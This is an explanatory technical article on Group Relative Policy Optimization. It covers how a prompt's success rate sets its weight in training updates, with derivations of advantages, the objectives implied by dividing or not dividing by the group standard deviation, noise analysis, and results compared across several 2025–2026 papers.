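# How prompt difficulty weights learning in group-relative reinforcement learning

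## How a group of sampled answers becomes a training update

Group-relative reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The trainer samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. The best-known form is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Developers use it after pretraining (the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text), mostly to improve reasoning in mathematics, code and other subjects where a program can check the answer. Because each answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt, a prompt's effect on the model depends on how often the model already answers it correctly. If the model always or never solves a prompt, there are no differences in score to learn from.

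*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) groups methods of adjusting a pretrained model by what they train against. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, preference tuning uses a learned judge of quality, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check. GRPO can use a learned judge, and originally did, but prompt difficulty has its strongest effect with verifiable rewards, because rewards of 1 and 0 make ties common.

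### One prompt, one training step

The trainer gives the current model the same problem G times, for example a competition math problem whose answer is a single number. Sampling is random, so the answers differ. Each answer is called a *rollout*. Practitioners usually set the group size G to 8 or 16, more by convention than by calculation (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*).

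A *verifier* then assigns each rollout a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, used a simple rule as the verifier for its 26,000 mathematics questions. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Such a rule checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the right number through bad reasoning gets the same reward as a careful derivation. DeepSeek left proofs out of the question set because their correctness is difficult to determine.

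Suppose G = 8 and two rollouts are correct, so k = 2. The group's mean reward is 0.25, which is a rough estimate of the prompt's *success rate* p, the probability that the current model's answer earns the reward. If p is exactly 0.25, a group of eight has two correct answers only about 31% of the time, and none about 10% of the time.

GRPO turns the eight rewards into eight *advantages*, signed numbers that set how far to make each rollout more or less likely:

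$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which for rewards of 1 and 0 equals √(k(G − k))/G. In the example σ is about 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The two large positive advantages and six small negative ones sum to zero. The rarer outcome always gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If six of the eight rollouts had been right, each correct one would get +0.58 and each of the two wrong ones −1.73.

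Every token (a word or word fragment) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, whether or not the token helped. The optimizer then changes the model's parameters slightly, and later rounds sample from the updated model. Each step covers many prompts. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in total.

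### The gradient and its baseline

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the whole family of methods to a loop in which the model answers sampled prompts, an external source labels the answers good or bad, and the model is fine-tuned on the labelled answers. In their account, the fine-tuning looks like ordinary supervised learning on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by its advantage.

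The reason this works is the *policy gradient*, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises its expected reward fastest, estimated from the model's own samples. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training.) With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward on a prompt x is simply the success rate p, and

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

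where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives answer y, and R(y) is the reward. The derivation is short. The success rate is the sum of π_θ(y | x) over all correct answers, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The term ∇ log π is the direction that makes answer y more likely, and the reward decides how far to go in it.

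On its own, this formula reinforces the correct samples, ignores the wrong ones, and gives a noisy estimate when there are few samples. To reduce the noise, the trainer subtracts a number called a *baseline* from every reward before multiplying. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this leaves the average direction of the update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the particular answer. The probabilities of all answers sum to one, so the subtracted terms cancel in expectation.

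GRPO's baseline is the group mean, which includes the reward of the rollout being scored and so depends on that answer. Bay and Yearick show that this dependence makes no substantive difference. In a group of G rollouts, reward minus group mean equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between the reward and the mean reward of the other rollouts. The mean of the others is independent of the answer being scored, and the learning rate absorbs the constant factor, which is 7/8 for a group of eight.

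Subtracting the mean already partly accounts for difficulty, since a correct answer is far above average when the model rarely solves the prompt and barely above it when the model nearly always does. Dividing by σ, which the policy-gradient argument does not call for, multiplies every advantage in a group by the same factor, and that factor varies from prompt to prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called the result a question-level difficulty bias and removed the division.

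### The rest of the objective

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, put the advantages into this objective, which the trainer maximizes:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\ \ \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\ \big( \min(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \tilde{\rho}_{i,t} A_i) - \beta D_{i,t} \big) \Big]$$

The inner mean is over the tokens t of rollout i, so it divides by the rollout's length, and the outer mean is over the G rollouts. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when it was sampled, and ρ̃ is that ratio limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The term βD is the KL penalty described below.

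*Clipping* stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved past a set ratio in the desired direction. This matters when the trainer makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, because the model drifts from the version that generated them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's trainer generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches.

The *KL penalty*, with weight β, penalizes the model for moving its token probabilities away from those of a reference copy. DeepSeekMath set β to 0.04 and DeepSeek-R1 set it to 0.001. Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty, arguing that it is usually meant to keep the model in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier's accuracy isn't limited to such a region. Lambert reports that many setups for training reasoning models now omit it.

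An *entropy bonus* rewards the model for keeping its token probabilities spread out, so that it keeps sampling different answers. The original objective has no entropy bonus, but some later ones add one. For instance, the loss in *Incentivizing Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning for Post-Arrival Emergency Care Prediction* (2026) includes both terms, each with its own coefficient.

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't include the advantage, so they can still change the model slightly on a prompt where the group's advantages are all zero, unless the trainer discards the group.

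### Where the method came from

Before GRPO, this kind of training usually used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which takes its baseline from a *value model*, a second network that reads a partial answer and predicts the reward still to come. The value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it adds heavily to memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it has to be accurate at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. DeepSeekMath replaced the value model with the average reward of 64 sampled answers to the same question. The rewards came from a learned reward model, and DeepSeekMath notes that comparing answers to the same question suits such models, since developers typically train them on comparisons of that kind.

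In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 applied GRPO at a much larger scale and used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The paper also argues against using value models for long reasoning, because when a model often revises or contradicts its earlier working, the first half of an answer is a poor guide to the final reward.

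The report's own comparison favors GRPO over PPO less strongly than GRPO's later popularity might suggest. On the MATH benchmark, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ, a parameter of PPO's advantage estimator, had its common default value of 0.95, but came close to matching GRPO when λ was 1.0. Although this is only one comparison on one fairly small model, it supports DeepSeek's argument for GRPO, which rests on lower cost and less tuning rather than better peak performance.

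The models from both papers have since been superseded, but GRPO is still widely used. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) calls it a "de facto standard" for inducing reasoning, and Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, describes it as the optimizer behind most open-source reasoning models. Its place in the training pipeline has shifted somewhat. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) find that a growing number of developers use reinforcement learning to train separate specialists, then train a single model to imitate them all.

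### Where difficulty enters

A prompt's difficulty affects the update by helping determine whether the prompt enters the pool, whether its group contains both correct and incorrect answers, and how large those answers' advantages are.

Developers first choose a pool of training prompts. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics problems ranged from regional contests to international Olympiads, while Liu and colleagues trained on levels 3 to 5 of the MATH dataset. Some developers also remove prompts based on measured success rate. Excluded prompts have no direct influence on the model, however the rest of the algorithm works.

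The group for each prompt in the pool must be *mixed*, with at least one rewarded and one unrewarded rollout, or every advantage is zero. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates this with two questions and eight rollouts for each. The harder question yields no correct rollout and contributes nothing to the update, while the easier one gets more rollouts than it needs. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no refinement of the policy gradient will lead to progress.

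The scaling rule determines how strongly each mixed group counts. Dividing by σ enlarges the advantages most in groups where nearly all the rollouts agree. Liu and colleagues treat that as a distortion. Lambert is less sure, because a group with one success among many failures may contain the signal available from a hard problem, and removing the division weakens that signal.

In each of these places, difficulty means the current model's success rate, which can be very different from what a problem's human difficulty label suggests. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 500 problems from MATH. It solved 69.0% when given the bare question, 50.6% with the Qwen-Math prompt template, and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. Only the text around the problems changed, so the difficulty labels and the model's parameters were the same in all three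 runs. (Each run used the model's single most probable answer, so random sampling might have found a few successes even with the R1-Zero template.)

Success rates also change as the model trains. R1-Zero's run lasted 10,400 steps and went through its questions about 1.6 times, so it sampled more than half of them twice, with a different model each time. A question that produced sixteen failures the first time could produce a mixed group the second time, and one that had split evenly could produce sixteen successes and have no effect. The result is an *implicit curriculum*, a changing emphasis across prompts that nobody scheduled. A prompt can gain or lose weight even during steps that don't sample it, because updates from other prompts change the model too.

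## Calculating how much weight a prompt receives

When every reward is 1 or 0, a prompt's contribution to a training step is a weight multiplied by a direction. The weight depends only on how many of the prompt's G rollouts were correct, so anyone with the training log can compute it. The direction points from the wrong answers toward the correct ones.

### One factor, one contrast

Write s_i for the gradient of rollout i's log-probability, the direction that makes that rollout more likely. Let s̄₊ be the average of s_i over the k correct rollouts and s̄₋ the average over the G − k wrong ones. The prompt's contribution g is the average of A_i s_i over the group. All correct rollouts share the advantage (G − k)/(Gσ), and all wrong ones share −k/(Gσ). Write Δ for the *contrast*, the correct average minus the wrong one. Then

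$$g = \frac{1}{G}\left[ k\,\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,\bar{s}_+ \;-\; (G-k)\,\frac{k}{G\sigma}\,\bar{s}_- \right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\cdot\Delta = \sigma\Delta$$

The middle fraction, k(G − k)/G², equals σ², so one factor of σ remains. Bay and Yearick prove the identity for a single group of any size and a model with any number of parameters. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, had already written GRPO's update in this form.

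Dr. GRPO, the variant in which Liu and colleagues removed the division, leaves each advantage at reward minus mean. There is then no σ in the denominator to cancel, and the factor on the contrast is σ². So dividing by the standard deviation does not give every prompt an update of the same size. It replaces a factor of σ² with a factor of σ, which still falls as the group becomes more lopsided, only less steeply. For a group of eight:

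| Correct answers (k) | Advantages with division (correct / wrong) | Advantages without division | Factor with division (σ) | Factor without division (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 | +1.29 / −0.77 | +0.63 / −0.38 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Groups with five, six or seven correct answers have the same factors as groups with three, two or one, respectively. The lone correct answer in the top row has the largest advantage in the table, but its prompt has the smallest factor because there is only one such answer and the seven wrong ones have small advantages. That prompt's factor is 66% of an evenly split prompt's with the division and 44% without it.

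The identity applies to the first update from a fresh batch, before clipping has any effect, and it leaves out the KL penalty. It still holds when GRPO divides by answer length, if s_i is the per-token average gradient.

The length of the update depends on both σ and the length of the contrast, which differs between prompts, although Bay and Yearick sometimes write as if σ were the whole length. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports smaller gradient norms on harder subsets of training problems than on easy ones. σ alone cannot explain that pattern, since it is the same for a group with one correct answer in eight as for a group with seven. Perhaps the hard subsets produced more all-wrong groups than the easy subsets produced all-right groups, or perhaps the contrasts were shorter on the hard subsets.

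### The objective each rule implies

The factor on the contrast also determines what the training maximizes. In a very large group, the average gradient over correct answers approaches ∇log p, which equals ∇p/p. Over wrong answers it approaches ∇log(1 − p), which equals −∇p/(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_- \;\to\; \frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

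Since σ² approaches p(1 − p), the undivided update approaches ∇p, and Dr. GRPO maximizes the plain success rate averaged over prompts. GRPO's update, with σ in place of σ², approaches

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left( 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} \right)$$

Thrampoulidis and colleagues published this result in October 2025, as did Davis and Recht. The function 2·arcsin√p rises from 0 to π as p goes from 0 to 1, steeply at both ends and more gently in the middle.

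The same reasoning works for any rule that scales the centered rewards by a function of the success rate p, which *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls c(p). The update is then c(p)∇p, and the implied objective is the function whose slope is c(p).

Rejection sampling, an older and simpler method, fine-tunes the model on its correct answers only, weights them equally, and skips prompts that have none. The average gradient over correct answers points in the direction of ∇log p, so the implied objective is close to log p. Because some groups contain no correct answer, the expected update with M samples per prompt is ∇log p multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)^M, the chance of at least one success. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, notes that no fixed number of samples gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log p. Davis and Recht describe a version that avoids this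 problem by sampling each prompt until a set number of correct answers appear, though a very hard prompt may then need an unlimited number of samples.

Suppose a model could gain five percentage points on one of two prompts, raising its success rate either from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 55%. If the objective is the plain success rate, the two gains count equally. The first gain raises the arcsine objective by 0.19 and the second raises it by 0.10, about half as much. The same gains raise log p by 0.69 and 0.10, a ratio of more than seven to one. A gain from 90% to 95% raises the arcsine objective by 0.19, the same as the gain from 5% to 10%, but it raises log p by only 0.05, the smallest increase of the three.

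All these objectives have the same maximum, a model that solves every prompt every time. Davis and Recht point out that with a single prompt, maximizing any of them is the same problem, because each increases with p. The objectives differ when many prompts share one set of parameters and an update that helps one prompt helps another less, or harms it. Davis and Recht compare choosing an objective to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers. They see no reason to prefer any rescaling to the plain success rate, and say that the effect of rescaling across many prompts is hard to guess.

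The arcsine result assumes that the trainer makes one update per batch of rollouts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues distinguish this setting from GRPO's original clipped objective, which allows several updates per batch. Many implementations also add a small constant ε to the σ they divide by, to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that as ε grows, the implied objective moves back toward the plain success rate, so a large ε partly undoes the division by σ.

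### Three things called "weight"

Writers on GRPO use the word "weight" for at least three quantities, which respond differently to difficulty.

One measure of a prompt's weight is the advantage of a single rollout. Under GRPO, a correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the prompt's success rate, so the advantage keeps growing as successes become rarer. *Cord* (2026), a paper on a decoding method for diffusion language models, calculates that in a finite group of K rollouts, a lone success or failure has a weight of order √K, compared with order one in a balanced group.

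Another measure is the push of the whole prompt, which is the factor that multiplies its contrast. Under GRPO this factor is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks toward both extremes. In *Harder Is Better*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) measure nearly the same thing by summing the absolute advantages in a group, which gives 2G√(p(1 − p)). For eight rollouts, the sum is 5.3 with one correct answer and 8 with four. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) derives the same sum and notes that it is symmetric, so a prompt with a 25% success rate gets the same importance as one at 75%.

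The last is c(p), the value of one unit of improvement in p under the objective. Under GRPO this is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises toward both extremes, the opposite of the push. The push equals this value multiplied by p(1 − p), a factor that reflects how slowly a success rate near 0 or 1 moves for a contrast of a given size and doesn't come from the training rule.

For each of the three, the table gives the ratio of its size at p = 0.05 to its size at p = 0.5 in the large-group limit.

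| Training rule | Implied objective | Advantage of a correct rollout | Push of the prompt | Value of a unit of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | p | 1.9 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 2·arcsin√p | 4.4 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Divide by the variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 10 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 10 | 1.9 | 10 |

### Why two papers describe opposite biases

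Liu and colleagues use "question-level difficulty bias" to mean that prompts the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails receive too much weight. Two months later, in *DisCO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) used almost the same phrase to complain that such prompts receive too little. In their example, a question with one correct solution in ten trials is a chance to improve the model, but GRPO largely overlooks it. Dai and colleagues agree that such prompts receive too little weight, and *MCPO* (2026) calls the pattern a "severe misallocation" of weight.

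Both descriptions of GRPO are accurate because they use different baselines. Liu and colleagues compare it with the undivided update, which gives a prompt at 5% 19% of the weight of a prompt at 50%. GRPO raises that to 44%. Li and colleagues compare it with a rule that gives every question's contrast the same factor, which would make the figure 100%. They disagree about which baseline is right, and that can't be settled by algebra.

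Dr. GRPO still has a question-level weight, p(1 − p), as *DisCO* correctly observes, but this weight is steeper than GRPO's in relative terms. A question at p = 0.1 has 60% of the peak weight under GRPO and 36% under Dr. GRPO. *DisCO* describes Dr. GRPO's weight as milder, and its absolute values do span a narrower range, but a uniform change of scale matters little because the learning rate can absorb it. By the paper's own standard, dropping the division makes the weighting of questions worse.

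Their preferred rule also has an implied objective. Giving every contrast a factor of 1 makes the update ∇p/(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Davis and Recht obtain the same function by dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation. Dai and colleagues obtain it by dividing by the mean absolute deviation, which is exactly twice the variance when rewards are 1 or 0. To test the idea, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO's question weight removed. The share of questions the model always solved rose faster than under ordinary GRPO, and the share it never solved fell lower. This is evidence about how quickly one small model fits its questions, but whether to keep the division in practice also depends on benchmark results and stability.

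In real training groups, the extra multiplier from dividing by σ varies less than one might expect from the large-group formula. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that 1/σ in mixed groups averages 2.84 for prompts that earlier work had labeled unlearnable and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%.

### What the division does to noise

There is a statistical reason for stopping at the standard deviation. In every mixed group, GRPO's squared advantages add up to the same total:

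$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i - \bar{r})^2 = \frac{G\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = G$$

When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation σ, their squares sum to 8 in any mixed group of eight rollouts, meaning one with both correct and wrong answers. With one correct answer, the correct rollout contributes 7 and each of the seven wrong ones contributes 1/7. With four correct, each rollout contributes 1. A rollout's gradient is mostly noise because it sums the gradients of thousands of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with whether the answer was right. If that noise is independent across rollouts and about equally large in each, its variance in the group's update is proportional to the sum of squared advantages. Every mixed group then adds about the same amount of noise to the batch, whatever its success rate. Without the division by σ, the sum for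 a group of G rollouts is Gσ², so groups with mostly correct or mostly wrong answers add less noise as well as less signal.

The assumption of equal noise is only approximate. Decugis and colleagues note that wrong answers are often longer than correct ones and differ from them in entropy. The division also does not make any one group more informative, because it multiplies that group's signal and noise by the same number.

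Equalizing the push instead adds noise for very easy and very hard prompts. Under Dai and colleagues' rule, when only one of eight answers is correct, it has an advantage of +4 and each wrong answer has −0.57. The squared advantages sum to 18.3, compared with 8 for an even split of correct and wrong answers, so the noise variance is more than twice as large for the hard prompt.

Statisticians have long used the arcsine for a related reason. If X is the number of successes in M trials, the variance of X/M depends on the true success rate, while the variance of arcsin√(X/M) is nearly constant. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note the connection but leave open whether it makes training more stable.

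### What changes in a group of eight

The arcsine objective describes very large groups. In a real one, k varies from draw to draw, and the expected push is the average of σ over those draws:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}$$

Bay and Yearick compare this with the large-group value √(p(1 − p)). A group of eight averages 93% of that value at p = 0.5 but only 54% at p = 0.05. The whole shortfall at p = 0.05 comes from the roughly 66% of groups that contain no correct answer and so contribute nothing. In the remaining groups, σ averages 0.35, well above the large-group value of 0.22.

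They also approximate the fraction delivered as 1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)). This works for moderate success rates and large groups but overestimates the fraction at the extremes, giving 67% in one case where the true figure is 54%. Using the exact sum, they calculate that reaching 95% of the large-group push takes 11 rollouts at p = 0.5, 36 at p = 0.1 and 69 at p = 0.05.

Group size matters much less without the division. The average of σ² is exactly p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G, so a group of eight reduces every prompt's weight by one eighth and leaves the relative weights unchanged. With the division, the hardest and easiest prompts lose the largest share of their weight, which reduces the bias that Liu and colleagues described. A unit of improvement at p = 0.05 is worth 2.3 times as much as one at p = 0.5 in the large-group limit, but only 1.33 times as much in groups of eight. As p approaches 0, the value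 of a unit of improvement grows without bound in the large-group limit, while in a group of G it cannot exceed √(G − 1), or 2.65 for eight rollouts.

### How much of the total push moves

How much this matters in a training run depends on how many prompts are near the extremes. Bay and Yearick use Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each listed with its success rate over 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They call a problem extreme if its success rate is below 10% or above 90%, and medium if it is between 40% and 60%.

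| Share of total push | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme problems, large-group limit | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Medium problems, large-group limit | 22.8% | 17.5% |
| Extreme problems, simulation with G = 8 | 14.3% | 17.0% |

The division therefore nearly doubles the extreme problems' share in the large-group limit, but adds less than three percentage points at a group size that developers use.

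The simulation ran 150 training steps on 6,000 artificial prompts, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. A separate parameter set each prompt's success rate, so training on one prompt could not affect another, and every contrast had the same length. The simulation is therefore a good check on the formulas but a weak guide to language models, where prompts share parameters. The large-group shares are also calculated as if all contrasts were equally long. They describe one model at one moment, and more of the same problems would be easy for a stronger model.

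### Do hard prompts' correct answers get too little credit?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, make a different claim about difficulty, which concerns the group mean and would hold without any division. They compare the advantage a rollout receives, its reward minus the group mean, with the advantage it would receive if the trainer knew the true success rate p and subtracted that instead. They prove that, among mixed groups, the advantage a rollout receives is too low on average when p is below 0.5 and too high when p is above 0.5. They conclude that training gives too little credit to correct answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy ones.

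The cause is the selection of mixed groups, which makes a hard prompt seem easier than it is. A prompt with a 5% success rate produces a mixed group of eight only when at least one answer is correct, so the group mean is at least 12.5%. For any prompt with p below 1/8, the group mean overestimates p in every mixed group of eight.

Yang and colleagues state that the error averages zero over all groups, mixed or not. As *Le Critique* (2026) also notes, the group mean only rescales the expected gradient by a constant, which is the 7/8 given earlier for groups of eight. It therefore introduces no important bias.

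The figures for p = 0.05 and G = 8, without division by σ, show where the error falls:

| | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage if p were known | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| Average advantage in mixed groups | +0.83 | −0.145 |
| Average advantage over all groups | +0.83 | −0.044 |

Yang and colleagues are right that the correct answer receives less than 0.95. But the 0.83 it receives is 7/8 of 0.95, and this reduction applies to all prompts and could be undone by a slightly higher learning rate. A correct answer on a prompt at p = 0.5 receives almost the same fraction of its true advantage in mixed groups, 88%. Selecting mixed groups has almost no effect on a hard prompt's correct answers, because a group that contains one is mixed unless all eight answers are correct. It mainly affects the wrong answers, whose penalty in mixed groups is nearly three times too large.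 All-wrong groups offset this exactly, because every answer in them has an advantage of zero.

Discarding the unanimous groups and refilling the batch with newly drawn prompts increases every prompt's expected contribution by the same factor, so the prompts' relative weights stay the same. Resampling one particular prompt until its group is mixed would change them.

The claim is stronger when the trainer divides by σ, a case that Yang and colleagues treat separately. If p were known, a correct answer at p = 0.05 would have an advantage of 4.36, but a group of eight can give it at most 2.65. This shortfall cuts the prompt's expected push to 54% of the large-group value. It is a shortfall only relative to the arcsine objective, so a developer who wants to maximize the plain success rate has no reason to correct it.

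### The proposed correction

Yang and colleagues' remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate of the model's accuracy over recent batches as an anchor. It multiplies each advantage by an exponential of the gap between the group's mean reward and the anchor. On prompts whose mean reward is below the anchor, this gives correct answers more weight and wrong ones less, and on easier prompts it does the reverse. With an anchor of 0.5 and one correct answer in eight, the gap is 0.375, so HA-DW multiplies the correct answer's advantage by 1.45 and each wrong answer's by 0.69, before applying a common scaling constant.

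After this change the advantages in a group no longer sum to zero. Decugis and colleagues list HA-DW among the methods whose total push on successes differs from their total push on failures, and they do not assign it an implied objective. Their formulas can still be used to calculate the value that HA-DW puts on a unit of p at a given moment. With the anchor at 0.5 and no division by σ, this value is about 1.5 times as high at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.5. It is equally high at p = 0.95, where the increase comes from larger penalties on wrong answers. HA-DW is therefore, in effect, a further reweighting by difficulty. In the large-group limit it raises the value of improvement at both extremes, although Yang and colleagues present it as restraining the exploitation of easy prompts.

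HA-DW's reweighting raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks in all nine combinations tested, by between 0.9 and 2.9 points. The tests added it to GRPO and two of its variants on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. With GRPO on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.7. That model gained 3.4% on the harder levels of the MATH500 benchmark, while its results on the easier levels stayed about the same.

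The gain on hard problems, which Yang and colleagues take as indirect confirmation of the bias, fits just as well with the simpler explanation that shifting weight toward rare successes helped these models whether or not it corrected a bias. Replacing the moving anchor with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave averages of 47.8 to 48.1, so well over half of the improvement didn't depend on tracking the model's progress. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the method with a reweighting of similar strength that ignores the selection effect. The fixed thresholds don't provide that comparison because they use the same exponential correction.

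## Choosing how to scale the advantages

After subtracting the group mean from each reward, a developer must choose what, if anything, to divide the result by. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation σ, and Dr. GRPO does not divide. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in the whole batch, which gives every prompt the same divisor. The last option is to divide by the group's mean reward, which is small for hard prompts and close to 1 for easy ones. The table gives the factor that multiplies a prompt's contrast in groups of eight, as a multiple of the factor for an evenly split group.

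| Divisor | 1 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Standard deviation of the batch | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Standard deviation of the group | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Mean of the group | 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

Only dividing by the group mean distinguishes hard prompts from easy ones. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation changes the size of the whole update from step to step, but within a step, prompts have the same relative weights as they would without division.

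### Curvature as a reason to divide

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing by σ gives each prompt a suitable step size. In gradient ascent, the safe length of a step depends on curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the parameters change. A long step overshoots where the slope changes quickly, so a standard step size is one over the largest possible curvature.

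The success rate p on a single prompt is an S-shaped function of the model's parameters. The curve is flat near 0 and 1, so its slope and curvature are small there. Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature is at most 4X²p(1 − p), where X bounds the size of the features from which the model computes its probabilities. The optimizer can therefore take a longer step on a prompt with low reward variance, p(1 − p), without overshooting.

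That bound alone would suggest dividing the advantages by the variance. Ge and colleagues divide by the standard deviation instead because the bound has to hold along the whole step. They show that the curvature stays below 2.5X²σ within a distance σ/X of the starting point. But a later lemma in the same paper limits how fast the variance can change as the parameters move, and it looks strong enough to make dividing by the variance safe too. If so, the curvature argument is a reason to divide, but it doesn't favor the standard deviation over the variance. The reason to prefer the standard deviation is sampling noise, which this analysis leaves out.

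With these bounds, GRPO's convergence guarantee equals the undivided method's guarantee multiplied by 2.5 times the average σ over prompts and training steps. GRPO's guarantee is better whenever that average is below 0.4. Most training sets should meet this condition, since σ cannot exceed 0.5 and prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves lower the average. Both guarantees are upper bounds, however, so a better guarantee does not necessarily mean that GRPO converges faster in practice.

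The proof assumes that each question has exactly one correct output, that the model is log-linear (fixed features with trainable weights), and that training uses each prompt's exact gradient. It also assumes that prompts are orthogonal, so an update on one doesn't affect any other. The objectives behind the different divisors disagree only when prompts compete, so this last assumption removes most of what is in dispute.

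Ge and colleagues tested the orthogonality assumption on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that gradients from different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but increasingly coupled later. They therefore propose a variant, IS-GRPO, whose guarantee does not require orthogonality. It samples prompts with probability proportional to σ and then divides by σ. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points along the gradient of the plain success rate. IS-GRPO thus keeps GRPO's step sizes but not its objective, so its guarantee does not apply to GRPO itself.

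They also tested the link between variance and curvature, using Fisher information (a measure of how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its parameters) as a substitute for curvature because it takes less compute. Fisher information had a moderate correlation of 0.41 with reward variance at the same checkpoint, in the direction the theory predicts, and almost none when the two came from different checkpoints.

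### What the division did on GSM8K

For the main comparison, Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that they split into an easy and a hard part. All runs used groups of eight, subtracted the group mean and lasted 500 steps. The table gives final accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across three seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers).

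| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the group | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Standard deviation of the batch | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

The methods performed equally well for the first 100 steps, when the prompts with mixed groups had similar success rates. After that, dividing by the group's σ did better on the hard problems than not dividing. The gap was about seven points by step 300 and about three by the end.

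The methods in the two lower rows give the prompts in a batch the same relative weights, so the 1.0 to 1.6 point difference between them must come from the overall size of the updates or from chance. Using the group's σ scored 1.1 to 2.6 points higher than using the batch's σ. That gap is the better estimate of how much the difficulty weighting added, but with three seeds it is not far above the noise.

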